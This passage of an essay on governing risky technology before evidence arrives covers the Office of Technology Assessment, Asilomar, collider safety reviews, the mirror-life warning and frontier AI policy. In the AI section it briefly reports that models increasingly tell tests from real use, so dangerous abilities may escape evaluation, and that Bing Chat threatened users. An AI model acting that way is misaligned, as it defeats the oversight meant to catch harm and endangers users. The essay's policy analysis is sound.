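OTA did best where the outcome depended on biology. It correctly expected medicines to come before crops because bacteria are easier to alter than plants, and it identified the step holding plant breeders back. It was less successful with industrial chemicals, partly because it assumed that oil would stay scarce. Oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s for reasons unrelated to genetics.

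The interferon forecast covered both success and disappointment, so it could hardly have been wrong. Covering both was honest, and it may help a legislator who wants to know what to watch, but it is less useful to an enforcer who has to decide whether to forbid the work.

OTA also thought that engineered microbes might one day clean up pollution, extract metals from ore or help recover oil, but called these uses speculative. It warned that releasing large numbers of microbes might disrupt ecosystems or harm people's health. OTA returned to planned releases in a 1988 special report, after two House committees had asked for a study of biotechnology. Assessors still study the cleanup of waste by engineered microbes. Orice Williams Brown (2026), acting head of Congress's auditor, included it in a list of recent studies given to the Senate in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

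OTA's report came late for anyone deciding whether to allow the experiments, although it was early for a chemical company planning its investments. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported in April 1981, five years after the thirty representatives made their request, that OTA considered the first fears of accidentally creating dangerous microbes largely ill-founded but still wanted strict controls on work with disease-causing organisms. By then most biologists in the field had reached the same conclusion, and the National Institutes of Health had relaxed its safety rules.

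The missile-defence papers also dealt with a young technology. The Cold War ended before the United States had built anything like the shield Reagan described, which seems to support the papers. But Democrats in Congress had used OTA's findings to reduce the programme, so the lack of a shield is not independent evidence that OTA was right.

These are two well-known subjects out of hundreds, so they cannot give a rate of success. They do show that competent assessors can work out a good deal about a new technology from known physics and biology. Neither subject required OTA to discover a mechanism of harm like the one that made CFCs dangerous.

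### Assessment during design

OTA assumed that experts could first describe a technology's effects and then leave the decision to politicians. Richard Sclove, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, objected that this hid the value judgments involved in choosing what to study and which effects mattered. He cited a 2004 European review that called OTA's approach the "classical" one. Critics also faulted OTA for overlooking effects that arise when apparently unrelated technologies interact, and for making little use of ordinary people's views.

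In the 1980s researchers in the Netherlands, among them Arie Rip and Johan Schot, began to develop an alternative called constructive technology assessment, which makes assessment part of the design process. Organisers bring engineers and companies together with future users, critics and regulators while the design can still change. The participants work through scenarios of how people might use the technology and what could go wrong, and the engineers revise the design. They repeat the exercise as the technology develops, so nobody has to forecast its whole future at the start.

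Constructive assessment responds to Collingridge more directly than OTA did, because it tries to produce knowledge while the technology is still easy to change. An engineer who takes part in the assessment can alter a drawing the next day, whereas a legislature may take years to act on a report. Constructive assessment could also show how people will react to a technology, which is hard to learn from scientific literature.

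The method is less useful against catastrophe. The organisers usually depend on the developers' cooperation and cannot stop a project. Repeated revision doesn't help if the first experiment could cause the disaster. Openness can also be dangerous. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, a meeting about the design would teach everyone in the room how to make the bomb. A narrow enforcer might use the method for technologies that become dangerous gradually, but it would need to do its most sensitive assessments in private, where fewer people could notice its mistakes.

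### The function in 2026

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it. From 2002 it gave some of the work to its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which began with a study of fingerprints and other biometrics for border security. GAO had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a larger science and technology team, which had produced 32 assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025).

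Brown lists more than 40 assessments since 2019, some still in progress. Three concern generative AI. Others cover technologies long in use, such as PFAS, persistent chemicals that manufacturers have sold since the mid-twentieth century. Brown also told the Senate that requests and legal mandates from Congress consistently take up 95 per cent or more of GAO's resources. GAO therefore depends on questions from legislators, as OTA did.

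GAO has made a small return to Daddario's idea. In 2025 it began a series of papers on emerging technologies, the first covering gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. The second, in April 2026, covered brain implants that enhance human abilities, general-purpose robots and the removal of debris from orbit. But GAO as a whole is shrinking. Its 2027 budget request would pay for about 10 per cent fewer staff than it had in late 2024. Its funding is also open to political attack. The National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress's Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake* describes a House bill that would have cut GAO's budget by about half, to $415.4 million for 2026. Congress eventually kept it at about $812 million.

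Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that members of both parties have introduced another bill to revive OTA as a separate office, with AI as a main reason. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office will last only if members learn to bring it their questions early. OTA's experience suggests that this will be difficult, since members mostly asked about matters they were already fighting over.

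### How far the experience applies to an enforcer

A narrow enforcer would face some of OTA's practical problems. An office of OTA's size, producing 20 to 30 reports a year, would take 17 to 25 years to study 500 research directions once. At half a million dollars each, the studies would cost only about $250 million, and a larger staff could do more of them at once. But each study would still take a year and a half or more, and some control windows may be shorter than that. The enforcer would therefore have to screen most research quickly and reserve full assessments for the few directions that showed warning signs.

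A global enforcer would need the right to choose its own subjects, and money that the people it offended could not take away. OTA's director had that right on paper, but when Peterson tried to use it he angered Hatch, and he resigned soon afterwards. A global enforcer might be secure enough to ignore such pressure, but it would then have less reason to listen to its critics, because the threat of closure helped keep OTA attentive to its own.

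Enforcement power would make it harder for an assessor to get candid information. People on every side of a dispute, including company executives, could speak frankly to OTA because they had little to fear from an office that could only write reports. Scientists and companies would be more guarded with an agency that could close their laboratories, and it would probably need inspectors to learn things that people told OTA voluntarily.

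A narrow enforcer would also have different incentives from OTA's. It would lose little by stopping harmless research, so it would be inclined to ban too much. OTA got into trouble when it gave unwelcome warnings, and it became easy to abolish when it gave few. Either way, its staff had little reason to exaggerate a danger. OTA's caution is not evidence that an enforcer would be cautious, because OTA could not ban anything. Critics had feared "technology arrestment", but the sponsors had removed the office's power to stop technologies before it opened.

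## Research halted or cleared in advance: recombinant DNA, particle colliders and mirror life

The Office of Technology Assessment could describe a danger but had to leave the response to others. In three other cases, scientists themselves decided whether research should go ahead, and did so before it had harmed anyone. Molecular biologists paused some of their own genetic-engineering experiments in 1974. Physicists cleared two particle colliders to run, in 1999 and 2008. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to stop anyone from creating mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

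### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the bacterium. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

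In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their species did not already have. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories admitted that they had little data and that nobody had demonstrated the risk. By Collingridge's standard, they did not know enough to warrant control. But they asked only for a pause until an international meeting early the next year. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

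About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, so the meeting dealt mainly with laboratory accidents. The participants decided that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated danger. These precautions included physical containment, which ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, would still have to wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into rules that applied to the research it funded but not to private companies.

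The first containment grades were educated guesses, but evidence soon accumulated. In 1977 specialists at a meeting concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to make the laboratory strain of *E. coli* cause epidemics. Biologists also discovered that year that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove. A bacterium that received a random piece of animal DNA would therefore seldom make a working animal protein.

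Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH tested the fear that had stopped Berg. In a high-security laboratory, they put the whole genome of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli*. None of the mice they gave the live bacteria to became infected. Some forms of the viral DNA could still cause an infection when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, around the time these results appeared.

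A complete ban would have prevented that experiment. The graded rules let researchers learn on a small scale, behind barriers that would probably have held if the danger had been moderate. The rules would have been much less useful against an organism that nobody could recapture after a single escape.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together, newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the Earth. The best-known fear was that the collisions would produce strangelets, the hypothetical lumps of matter in Bostrom's Type-0 example. Others were that they would produce tiny black holes or trigger a change in the state of empty space that would spread at almost the speed of light.

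The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review these possibilities. They relied largely on evidence from natural collisions. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, so such nuclei have been striking its surface for billions of years at energies comparable to Brookhaven's without destroying it.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, conducted similar reviews of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008. The second estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth. But the comparison is incomplete, because anything a cosmic ray creates here keeps moving at high speed and might pass straight through the planet, while a collider could create something slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore turned to white dwarfs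 and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such particles. If cosmic rays created dangerous black holes, these stars would have been destroyed long ago, but astronomers can see old white dwarfs and neutron stars.

Neither laboratory restricted its collisions because of the reviews. Both machines have since run for many years without any sign of the feared effects.

The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the Brookhaven assessments for failing to settle in advance how small a risk would be acceptable. One published upper limit on the risk was about 1 in 50 million. With a world population of six billion, that would still have allowed an expected loss of 120 lives, not counting future generations.

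Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general objection in *Probing the Improbable*. A safety calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The argument might contain a mistake in its theory, its model or its arithmetic, so the full chance is:

chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

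Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion risk of disaster. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the full risk is about 1 in 10 million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, and making the original calculation more precise would not reduce it.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued that one argument cannot justify a probability far smaller than the chance that the argument is wrong. They did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. Several independent arguments can justify a lower probability than one can, because all of them would have to fail. The observations of the Moon and of dense stars provide some of this added support, but both rely on the same understanding of how particles collide.

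The objection matters a great deal to an enforcer who could not intervene later. Under the earlier model, if a catastrophe is a million times as bad as losing a harmless research direction, such an enforcer should ban anything with a risk above about 1 in a million. A calculated risk of 1 in a billion is far below that threshold. But if the argument behind the calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100 if it were, the risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is above the threshold, so the enforcer should refuse permission.

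### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules. The body breaks them down slowly and often does not react to them, so they may become long-lasting medicines.

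A mirror organism would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it proceeds by small steps and would have to reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). It focused on bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply inside an animal or plant that could hardly detect it. Laboratory experiments give this fear some support. Mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies.

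Outside the body, the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack mirror ones. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". A separate technical report described the biology at length and, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), estimated that such a bacterium could be made in 10 to 30 years on current trends.

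Adamala and colleagues rejected the kind of compromise that biologists had reached at Asilomar. Researchers might design a mirror bacterium that could not live outside the laboratory, but it could evolve, somebody could make a mistake, or others could copy the work without the safeguards. Doctors might treat some patients, and farmers might protect some crops, but nobody could protect every wild species. They therefore recommended that researchers not create mirror organisms, even contained ones, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

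### Why experts changed their minds

Several of the scientists who signed the warning had previously wanted to make mirror life. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had worked toward mirror cells. She told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that she could list the steps needed to build one, and that none depended on a breakthrough that might never come.

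Until then, many people had thought that mirror life would be unusually safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that it could serve as a system for experiments and industry that would not interact with the rest of life and that ordinary viruses could not infect. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts that when a journalist asked Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they could not infect people. Church later signed the warning.

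James Lovelock had made much the same mistake about CFCs. In both cases, the property that made the invention look safe was the source of the danger. A mirror bacterium might survive because other organisms could not attack it.

In 1992 scientists writing in *Science* had already warned that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and had urged anyone thinking of making them to consider this first. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation nevertheless awarded $4 million to a project to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European public funders supported related work. Ireland reports that researchers have since reduced or abandoned these projects.

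Scientists had identified the basic hazard of mirror life by 1992, but nobody studied it thoroughly for more than thirty years. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) attributes the delay to the belief, until recently, that building mirror life was a remote possibility. It is reasonable to put off studying remote hazards, but serious assessment may then start only after funders have begun to pay for the research.

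### How strong the evidence is

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the warning. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, that the evidence for immune evasion is weak. In some animal studies, short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. Perrin adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on chirality and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than drug-resistant germs or diseases that jump from animals to people.

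*Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that antibiotics bound less well to mirror targets in computer models, which is some evidence against Perrin's point about antibiotics. WHO accepts that a few existing antibiotics should work and that chemists could develop more, but thinks it would probably be impossible to protect every affected species. Even if Perrin is right about treating patients, antibiotics would do little to protect forests or wild animals.

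The dispute about immunity is harder to settle with current knowledge. At a US National Academies workshop in September 2025, participants disagreed about whether mirror cells could survive in nature, whether predators could eat them and how quickly immune systems would respond. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists one speaker's observation that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking, and another's suggestion that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism.

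Researchers can investigate much of this without making the organism. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026) identifies questions that scientists can study without making mirror life easier to create. Their organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, offers grants for such work. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert there, thinks researchers should next check whether the immune system really would fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Scientists could, for instance, expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules. Such tests could weaken or strengthen the case for the ban, though they would not show how a whole organism behaves in a forest.

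The case for a ban does not require much confidence in the warning, because the organism would be of so little use. Its main practical benefit would be producing mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. If the loss were the same as in the collider example, and a disaster again could not be stopped later, a ban would be justified at any risk above about 1 in 10,000, even if the organism were a hundred times as useful as an ordinary research direction. Perrin's objections are a reason to think the danger is smaller than Adamala and colleagues fear, but it would have to be very much smaller for the experiment to be worthwhile.

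### Responses since the warning

In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. Many attendees signed an appeal that nobody create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", as quoted by Think Global Health. Meetings followed that year at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester, and *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium on regulation in Tokyo.

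UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to Ireland. Several American funders announced they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

In its questions and answers of 5 February 2026, WHO said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and appeared to offer few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, but it announced no restrictions. In *Mirror Life*, a brief dated 9 March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board proposed a global forum to define red lines and recommended that countries put safeguards in place well before anyone could make a mirror organism.

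In 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly stated that nobody should ever create mirror life and called for national and international rules, according to the biosecurity newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026). The same year, the British government promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks, including through international discussions.

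Even so, most of these responses are advice or voluntary promises. In *Слишком опасно. Ученые бьют тревогу из-за новой формы жизни*, an article for a Russian news agency, Andreev (2026) reports that *The Economist* was still urging regulators in October 2026 to act before mirror life became real. The article's headline includes a warning that a total ban would only do harm.

The organisations that agree are also not fully independent of one another. Eleven of the scientists who signed the warning advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to continue the discussion, which asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. The Fund also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is preparing recommendations on where to put safeguards. Two of the group's four co-chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the warning.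 Ten endorsements from overlapping groups are much weaker evidence than ten separate assessments, though the overlap does not make the warning wrong, since the people who know most about a danger usually organise the response. The clearest outside check came from the German Central Committee on Biological Safety, which examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings.

According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a debate in Geneva in June 2026 highlighted that mainstream public agencies had funded the early research, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk and the far future have been associated with the recent warnings. Participants asked whose views were shaping the agenda and who was still missing from it.

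### Where to draw the line

Fady considers a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life uncontroversial. He was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately adopted such a moratorium. The rule would disrupt almost no current research. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman wrote in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (October 2025) that they knew of no researchers trying to make a mirror bacterium.

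A rule about aims is easy to get round. A laboratory sincerely trying to make medicines could develop most of what a mirror organism requires, and somebody else could then create the organism. Adamala and colleagues therefore also proposed stopping work earlier, before anyone produces a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and they suggested monitoring purchases of certain materials. They wanted no new restrictions on ordinary research into mirror molecules, and they thought that most work on synthetic cells should continue.

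The most disputed step is building a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in every living cell that assemble proteins from genetic instructions. A mirror ribosome would assemble mirror proteins, which would be useful to drug developers but would also remove an obstacle to mirror life. According to WHO, some scientists consider building one a red line. Others argue that it would be a valuable tool and still far from a living cell. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it provided nobody ever put it into an organism or a synthetic cell.

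Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror molecules, told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not "draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even a small breach would then put the world at risk. He adds that nobody has yet made a synthetic ribosome of either kind that works well enough for a cell. Research groups are trying to make one for reasons unrelated to mirror life, and Oehm says their progress is already eroding some of the possible lines.

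Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers clear, narrow red lines to broad frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. At the Washington workshop, James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund asked for unambiguous technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. Romy Chakraborty, another participant, thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk.

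Much of this disagreement is about how many difficult steps would remain after somebody made a mirror ribosome. Joel Schneider told the workshop that significant technical hurdles might remain between the ribosome and a self-replicating organism. If so, authorities could permit the ribosome and still have time to stop the later work. Andrew Ellington thought the ribosome might open a viable path to self-replication, in which case permitting it would leave authorities much less time to intervene.

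In the enforcer's model, suppose that this line of work, if not stopped, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the loss would be 1,000,000 units, where one unit is the benefit of one harmless research direction. If a rule that forbids only the organism gives the enforcer a 50 per cent chance of stopping the work in time, the expected loss is 500 units. If forbidding the ribosome as well raises that chance to 90 per cent, the expected loss falls to 100. Forbidding the ribosome is then worthwhile if a mirror ribosome is worth less than 400 units. It gains nothing if the later steps are so hard that the enforcer would stop the work 90 per cent of the time anyway. Nobody knows the real numbers. Research on the remaining obstacles would help to settle the question, but it would need care because a detailed study could also help someone to overcome them.

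Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, reports that many of the people she consulted feel it is too early for rules. She challenges this view by asking what signs would show that it was no longer too early, and who is responsible for watching for them. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, find few dependable early warnings, so adjusting the rules as evidence arrives would give little protection. They also think containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment.

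### Evidence from nature, parts and small trials

Scientists had different ways to learn about the danger in each case, and this affected how strict they needed to be. The collider physicists could wait and look for evidence in the sky, because something close to their experiment had already happened in nature. Molecular biologists had to do some of the research to learn whether it was safe, so a lasting ban would have prevented them from finding out. Biologists can study the parts of a mirror organism, but they have no natural one to compare with the whole.

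The three cases also differ in how much a halt would sacrifice. Recombinant DNA led within a decade to human insulin made by bacteria, so a permanent halt in 1974 would have been a serious loss. Brookhaven and CERN had already built expensive machines whose main purpose was to produce the collisions in question. A ban on mirror organisms would block little that people want, if it left mirror molecules alone. Cuéllar and colleagues make a similar comparison with nuclear weapons, whose control diplomats began to discuss in 1946, after the United States had used the bomb and when many countries wanted to keep the option of building one. Mirror life does not exist yet and seems to offer no comparable advantage.

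Mirror life is therefore an unusually easy case for early judgment. Almost nobody has direct evidence of the harm, but the mechanism is plausible, the benefit is small and people can still learn more under a ban. The mirror ribosome is closer to the usual Collingridge dilemma because it has real uses and people disagree about how dangerous it would be to allow it.

### Judgment or luck

Nothing terrible happened after biologists resumed recombinant DNA research or physicists turned on the colliders. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson wonders whether humanity was simply lucky, and notes that comparisons with better-known processes gave at best very weak upper limits on the risk. He suggests that whether people call such a risk tiny or unknowable depends on their philosophy of probability. People willing to put a number on any uncertainty can say that the reviews made disaster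 look less likely, while others may see the decision to proceed as a gamble.

A single safe outcome does little to settle whether a machine is dangerous. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a new machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world and that it has no chance of doing so. After the machine runs once and the world survives, the observer should still give the first possibility a probability of 49.97 per cent, because survival was almost as likely under the first possibility as under the second. If the world had been destroyed, no one would have been left to record it.

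Recombinant DNA has a much longer record, as thousands of laboratories have used it for decades. If each year of work in a laboratory carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of 10,000 laboratory-years without one would be about 1 in 22,000. The record is therefore strong evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA research is not that dangerous, though it is not evidence that the people at Asilomar had good grounds for thinking so in 1975.

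It is fairer to judge the recombinant DNA researchers' decision by how it would have turned out if they had been wrong. They held back the experiments that worried them most and allowed the rest at a scale where a small accident might have revealed a moderate danger, which was a sound approach to moderate dangers. But if one escaped bacterium could have started an unstoppable epidemic, they would have been relying on luck, because people make mistakes even in high-security laboratories.

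The decision to run the collider depended more on argument than on trial. The survival of old neutron stars is better evidence of safety than the survival of the Earth, because astronomers would have been alive to notice if such stars were missing. The physicists therefore had a reason to expect safety before they turned on the machine. The remaining risk was that they had all made the same mistake.

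If a ban on mirror life succeeds, later generations will not know whether the 2024 warning prevented a catastrophe or stopped a harmless experiment. Their only evidence will be tests on the parts of a mirror bacterium, because nobody will have made a whole one.

### A research community instead of an enforcer

Eleven biologists called for the 1974 pause, a few physicists reviewed each collider, and thirty-eight scientists issued the mirror-life warning. No global authority made any of these decisions. Parson thinks small, close-knit groups can debate such risks with expertise and little inflammatory language. They can also act quickly. Berg's group obtained a worldwide pause with a letter, while governments took thirteen years from the first warning about CFCs to agree on limits.

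These groups also judged their own work. The molecular biologists of 1974 and the former mirror-cell researchers argued against their own immediate interests, which makes their warnings more credible. The collider laboratories, by contrast, commissioned reviews of machines they wanted to run. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may defend their own lines of research even if that work would help others create mirror bacteria, and they want ethicists, industry and civil society to help set the limits on research.

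Voluntary restraint works best while only a few laboratories have the necessary skill. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board expects mirror life to become cheaper and simpler to create, so that more people could attempt it. Some signatories of the entreaty argue in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is not enough, because a determined person would be hard to stop once the technology was feasible. Someone at the Geneva debate asked how the rest of the world could hold states to account if only the dozen or so able to do the research agreed on the red lines. Two speakers replied that the Montreal Protocol had lasted because most countries benefited from it, not only because of formal checks.

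A narrow enforcer could look for secret work and stop laboratories that ignored an appeal from their colleagues. But if one country or alliance tried to play that role, it could make the danger worse. Kalra and colleagues fear that a strategy confined to one bloc would provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They recommend that the United States work openly with China and renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it. An enforcer above all the states would have no rival to provoke. It would still have to inspect many laboratories that make mirror molecules for medicine, and determine whether a mirror ribosome was a drug-making tool or a forbidden step toward mirror life.

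## The dispute over acting before evidence on frontier AI

A ban on mirror life would disrupt little, because nobody has made the organism and few people want it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models, is a much harder case because companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it and hundreds of millions of people use it every week. People now argue about the Collingridge dilemma most often in relation to frontier AI.

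One reason for the dispute is that AI can advance faster than legislatures act. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature can spend that long on a single law. Legal scholars call this mismatch the "pacing problem", and Carvão, Adler and colleagues write in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that it makes Collingridge's dilemma worse.

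People come to depend on AI while its harms are still emerging. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments requested after a 2023 summit, that a small number of models underlie applications in health care, finance and education. A fault in one model can therefore appear in every application built on it, and repairing the fault after release disrupts those applications. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and nobody can recall a model once other people have copied its weights.

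### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It extends Collingridge's worry about entrenched technologies to bad rules.

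Some of the missing evidence does not exist yet. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. But companies already have other evidence that they do not share, such as what data they trained a model on and what went wrong during development. Withheld evidence was not the problem with CFCs before 1974, because nobody knew that they endangered the ozone layer. Governments can get the evidence AI companies hold by requiring them to disclose it.

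The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, also warned in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that clear evidence may come too late to be useful. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began publishing updates between editions because their yearly report on the evidence was too slow to keep up.

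*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that the case for regulation can get weaker as evidence accumulates, not stronger as people usually assume. For example, a lockdown is most useful at the start of an epidemic, when officials know least, and may achieve little once they understand the disease and it has spread everywhere.

The enforcer's model illustrates the risk of waiting for evidence. Suppose a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as losing a harmless research direction, and the enforcer has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous direction later. It should wait if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 1,000. If its chance of stopping the danger falls to 50 per cent while scientists study the question, it should keep waiting only if they find that the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 5,000. If their research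 is inconclusive, the enforcer will be worse off than when it started, because it will be less able to stop the danger.

### The argument over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI models, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had urged him to reject it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties.

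The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. In the 2024 article, they argued that the evidence for the risks addressed by "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard. They wanted researchers and policymakers to start by classifying the risks and studying AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already do with other technology. They would then classify the possible policies and draw up a blueprint matching them to different conditions in society.

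In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that demanding evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get. They describe how Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, and how the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and a system can work well for years before it fails disastrously, as the space shuttle Challenger did when it exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions.

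Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They complain that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later added a general note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not show that its standard of evidence is wrong, since scientists without such ties can also ask for better data.

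The paper's most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by forbidding them to release a certain model. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because such rules produce the missing evidence and mostly cause unnecessary paperwork if they prove mistaken.

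They would start with fifteen measures, including government institutes to study AI, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted fourteen of these at least in part, while the United States had only a government institute. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that puts some obligations on developers of frontier models.

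The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both think governments should collect more evidence and should be slow to impose drastic restrictions without it. Both also favoured registration, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues object that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in them. Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposes addressing the evidence dilemma through public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents. He and Casper both belong to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. The two sides disagree mostly about whether governments should make developers provide the evidence now.

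Process rules address the knowledge problem, and they work best when somebody has the evidence or can produce it safely. They do not settle what a government should do if the reports are still inconclusive when a company is about to train a model that might be catastrophic. Bommasani's standard would make a ban hard to justify at that point. Casper and colleagues say that uncertainty need not rule out a ban, but they do not say how much evidence would be enough.

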